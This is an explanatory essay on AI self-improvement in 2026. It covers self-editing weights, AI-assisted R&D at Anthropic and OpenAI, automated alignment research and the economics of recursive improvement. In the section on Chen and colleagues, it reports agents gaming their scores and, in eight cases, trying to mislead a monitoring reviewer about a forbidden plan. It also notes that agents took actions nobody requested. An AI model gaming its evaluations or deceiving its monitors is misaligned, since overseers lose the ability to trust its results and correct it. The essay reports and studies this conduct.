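In December 2026, a Polish press report, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), described an open language model that analyses its own errors and changes its parameters without retraining. The description matches *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November preprint by Fan, He and colleagues (2026).

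Researchers gave Qwen3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a workspace for running code. It could test itself up to 20 times in a session, but the software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out which weights to change.

The model's main fault was running out of tokens before it finished answering. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which the model finished more answers within its token limit. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Versions of the model with 4 and 9 billion weights damaged themselves by adding random noise, and the smallest version made no edit.

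In each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions, the model started from its original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and the other three edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions, but three independent results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance.

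The result is still remarkable, because the model diagnosed and fixed a real fault in itself. But the fix corrected a bad habit without teaching the model anything new about the world, and the model needed graded answers to find the fault. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the paper's automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November. It also describes an earlier experiment in which Astra edited a small model that tended to repeat itself, raising that model's mathematics score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely had this problem, so editing weights by reasoning may work mainly on faults with a simple cause.

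### Was Douglas right about 2026?

The closest thing to what Douglas predicted came from Google Research in October. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method in which a model alternates between a wake phase and a sleep phase. In the wake phase, it takes in new information and holds it in short-term components. In the sleep phase, it takes no input and moves what it learned into fresh weights, much as the truck model did when $w$ stayed fixed and $v$ learned about mountain roads. It then writes practice examples that mix different subjects and trains on the ones that pass a filter.

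In one test, models learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot the earlier languages, while the sleeping model forgot almost nothing, so its lessons accumulated. But learning a few languages involves far fewer lessons than an employee picks up in a year. People also still set the training rules, and the article treats use in Google's products as a future possibility.

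As of early December 2026, the published evidence doesn't confirm Douglas's prediction. A laboratory may have better unpublished results. Douglas could also argue that an agent that masters unfamiliar games using its own notes is satisfying enough, and for many short jobs it probably is. But Patel was asking for a worker that improves over months from its own experience, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show that.

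## How much do people still direct AI systems that improve AI?

A model whose weights no longer change can still help build its successor by writing training code, preparing data and running experiments. Its findings can shape the next model's weights. This is the widest feedback loop now attempted, because each cycle includes most of an AI laboratory's work.

The feedback thesis would be wrong if the loop ran without people, but models can do much of the work while the loop still depends on people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls self-improvement recursive only if each system helps to produce a successor that can make further improvements more easily, and if these gains continue from one system to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a rising share of work done by AI isn't enough, and any claim about such a loop has to specify where people take part. In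 each case it helps to ask who chose the question, who set the measure of success, who judged the result and who decided to carry on.

### Interns, assistants and a 26% share

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Claude "leads" 26% of it. The share had been under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise. Claude can also lead a project without having decided that it was worth doing. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating, so the index is too high if they tend to overrate Claude's part in a project.

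In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains.

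Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This may slightly overstate the agents' independence, because OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome, and researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect agents to manage.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. This measure probably understates the agents' influence, because it counts tokens, and a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says that people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

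OpenAI showed over the summer that people could still pause its AI research. After a security incident in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so the restriction redirected the research more than it slowed it.

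OpenAI next wants to build an automated researcher, by March 2028, that could set its own research questions instead of having people set them, according to Fortune (2026).

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

The best outside evidence on how much the models contribute came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and, after including other uncertainties, widened the range for the overall pace to 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el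 desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). People remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

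If models made half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would then take up most of the time. Something similar had already happened at Anthropic by June, when human code review had become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

The 12 is probably too high anyway, since it comes from informal polls. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on opinions. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's output. But he had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues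 disagree with his conclusion.

METR's November estimate has weaknesses too. The index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing it makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

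### When people choose the measure

Research agents need much less help when people give them a score to improve. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly learns from earlier results, designs a change, runs an experiment and analyses the outcome, much as AlphaEvolve did for algorithms. The system has reportedly produced breakthroughs in the architecture, data and training algorithms of AI models. People become "definers of problems". A better architecture helps the model that runs the search only after somebody has used it to train a new one, so the cycle isn't recursive just because it works on AI.

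Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe the most detailed experiment of this kind. The team, most of it at Anthropic, picked ten ways in which models misbehave, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or giving in to tricks that get round safety rules. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model:

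1. The agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing its method before it saw any score.
2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see. The agent then began again with a fresh context and a file of notes.

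The agents worked for up to 48 hours, or until the scores levelled off. Without Javed's engineers, they would then be idle.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark achieved half of the possible improvement. The program took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero. When the team let agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. When agents worked on several, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, for all ten problems.

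The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave each of them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative comparison used 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea and another 30 in which they chose their own direction. The results were about the same, so the agents didn't need a person to suggest an approach once people had chosen the problem and the measure.

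One test came closer to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more, so the gap between Sonnet 5's training and Anthropic's is probably larger than seven points.

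The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the team found such cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky result, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. People could catch this because they had set the rules and hidden a benchmark in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where no good benchmark exists, research can look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

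### Six days on one research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used research questions that had no score. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to be reliable. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's write-ups. They had spent months on the same questions, which is far beyond the range of METR's time horizons.

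The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People intervened three times, to work around a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft, but never to help with the research.

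The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when testing them. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. One author called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

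Throughout the work, the agents could have an AI reviewer read their drafts. In 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Jiang and colleagues saw similar behavior on much shorter problems, where models received good criticism but kept their first idea.

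Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The set-up may have encouraged weak negative results, since the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when it worked on one of the questions in different software. Anthropic restricts the use of its strongest model for this kind of research, so the team couldn't test it, and the best internal systems may do better.

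| | OpenAI's "intern" | Chen and colleagues' agents | Kirgis and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | OpenAI's researchers | The team | The papers' authors |
| Who set the measure? | The researchers, in defining the task | The team, with benchmarks | The team, with the conference's standards |
| Who judged the result? | The researchers | A scoring program | AI reviewers during the work, the authors at the end |
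| Who decided to carry on? | The researchers and their managers | The program, within the team's limits | The agents, within the team's limits |

The agents in the last column had the most freedom to judge their own progress and change course, and they used it badly. Their work was also harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed to their poor results. But the results fit the earlier evidence on self-correction, in which models did best when they got a clear verdict from an outside source.

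### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this explosion might not happen even if machines did all the research, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

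They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the amount of computing, stay the same. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research, and research produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its three links, and the acceleration sustains itself if

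$$a\times b\times c>1$$

Here $a$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% of extra research effort, $b$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and $c$ measures how much better algorithms raise that index. They estimate that $a$ is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that $c$ is about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points. The loop breaks even if 0.065 points add 1% to research effort, which makes $b$ about 15% per point.

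One estimate of how close Anthropic was to self-sustaining improvement compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when the benefit to engineers was still unclear, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to compound growth of 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then to about a third of a percent, and the effect dies away.

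The calculation is rough because the fourfold gain was self-reported and comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop further below the threshold. They also think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

METR's November report gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the same arithmetic, a doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model was less than four or five points ahead. Informal polls can't establish that, and making people faster at their own tasks speeds up research as a whole by less. But METR reported no sign of major bottlenecks to further progress.

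Bottlenecks can appear late, though. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from running its code and half from a design that only good judgment can improve. If agents made the first half free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It is plausible if agents remain much better at raising a score than at open-ended research, because they would quickly use up the improvements that a score can measure.

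The loop's strength is also separate from who directs it. The condition holds the number of human researchers constant but doesn't require it to be zero. A loop could therefore accelerate while people still choose every question, and a fully automatic loop could slow to a halt. METR's finding that progress nearly doubled with people in control is evidence that AI speeds up research, but it doesn't show that AI can teach itself without people.

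### Do models act only on prompts?

A language model computes nothing until a program gives it some text. Sceptics often describe this as doing nothing until someone prompts it, which is increasingly misleading about how people use agents. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received a research question and some general instructions, and worked for days. People wrote very few of the prompts that the models answered. The agents wrote prompts for other agents, and in the run with GPT-5.6 Sol, a program restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped before using up its budgets.

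A person still started the work, and people often have to keep the agents going. One of the agents declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. A researcher who cared about the question would probably have kept working. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

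Agents tested in 2026 also took sustained actions that nobody had requested, so the person who writes the prompt doesn't fully control what an agent does. This matters a great deal for safety, but it isn't evidence of learning, since an agent can pursue its own aim for days and retain nothing from the experience. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by contrast, did learn, because training updated its weights after every batch of answers, even though it never chose the questions.
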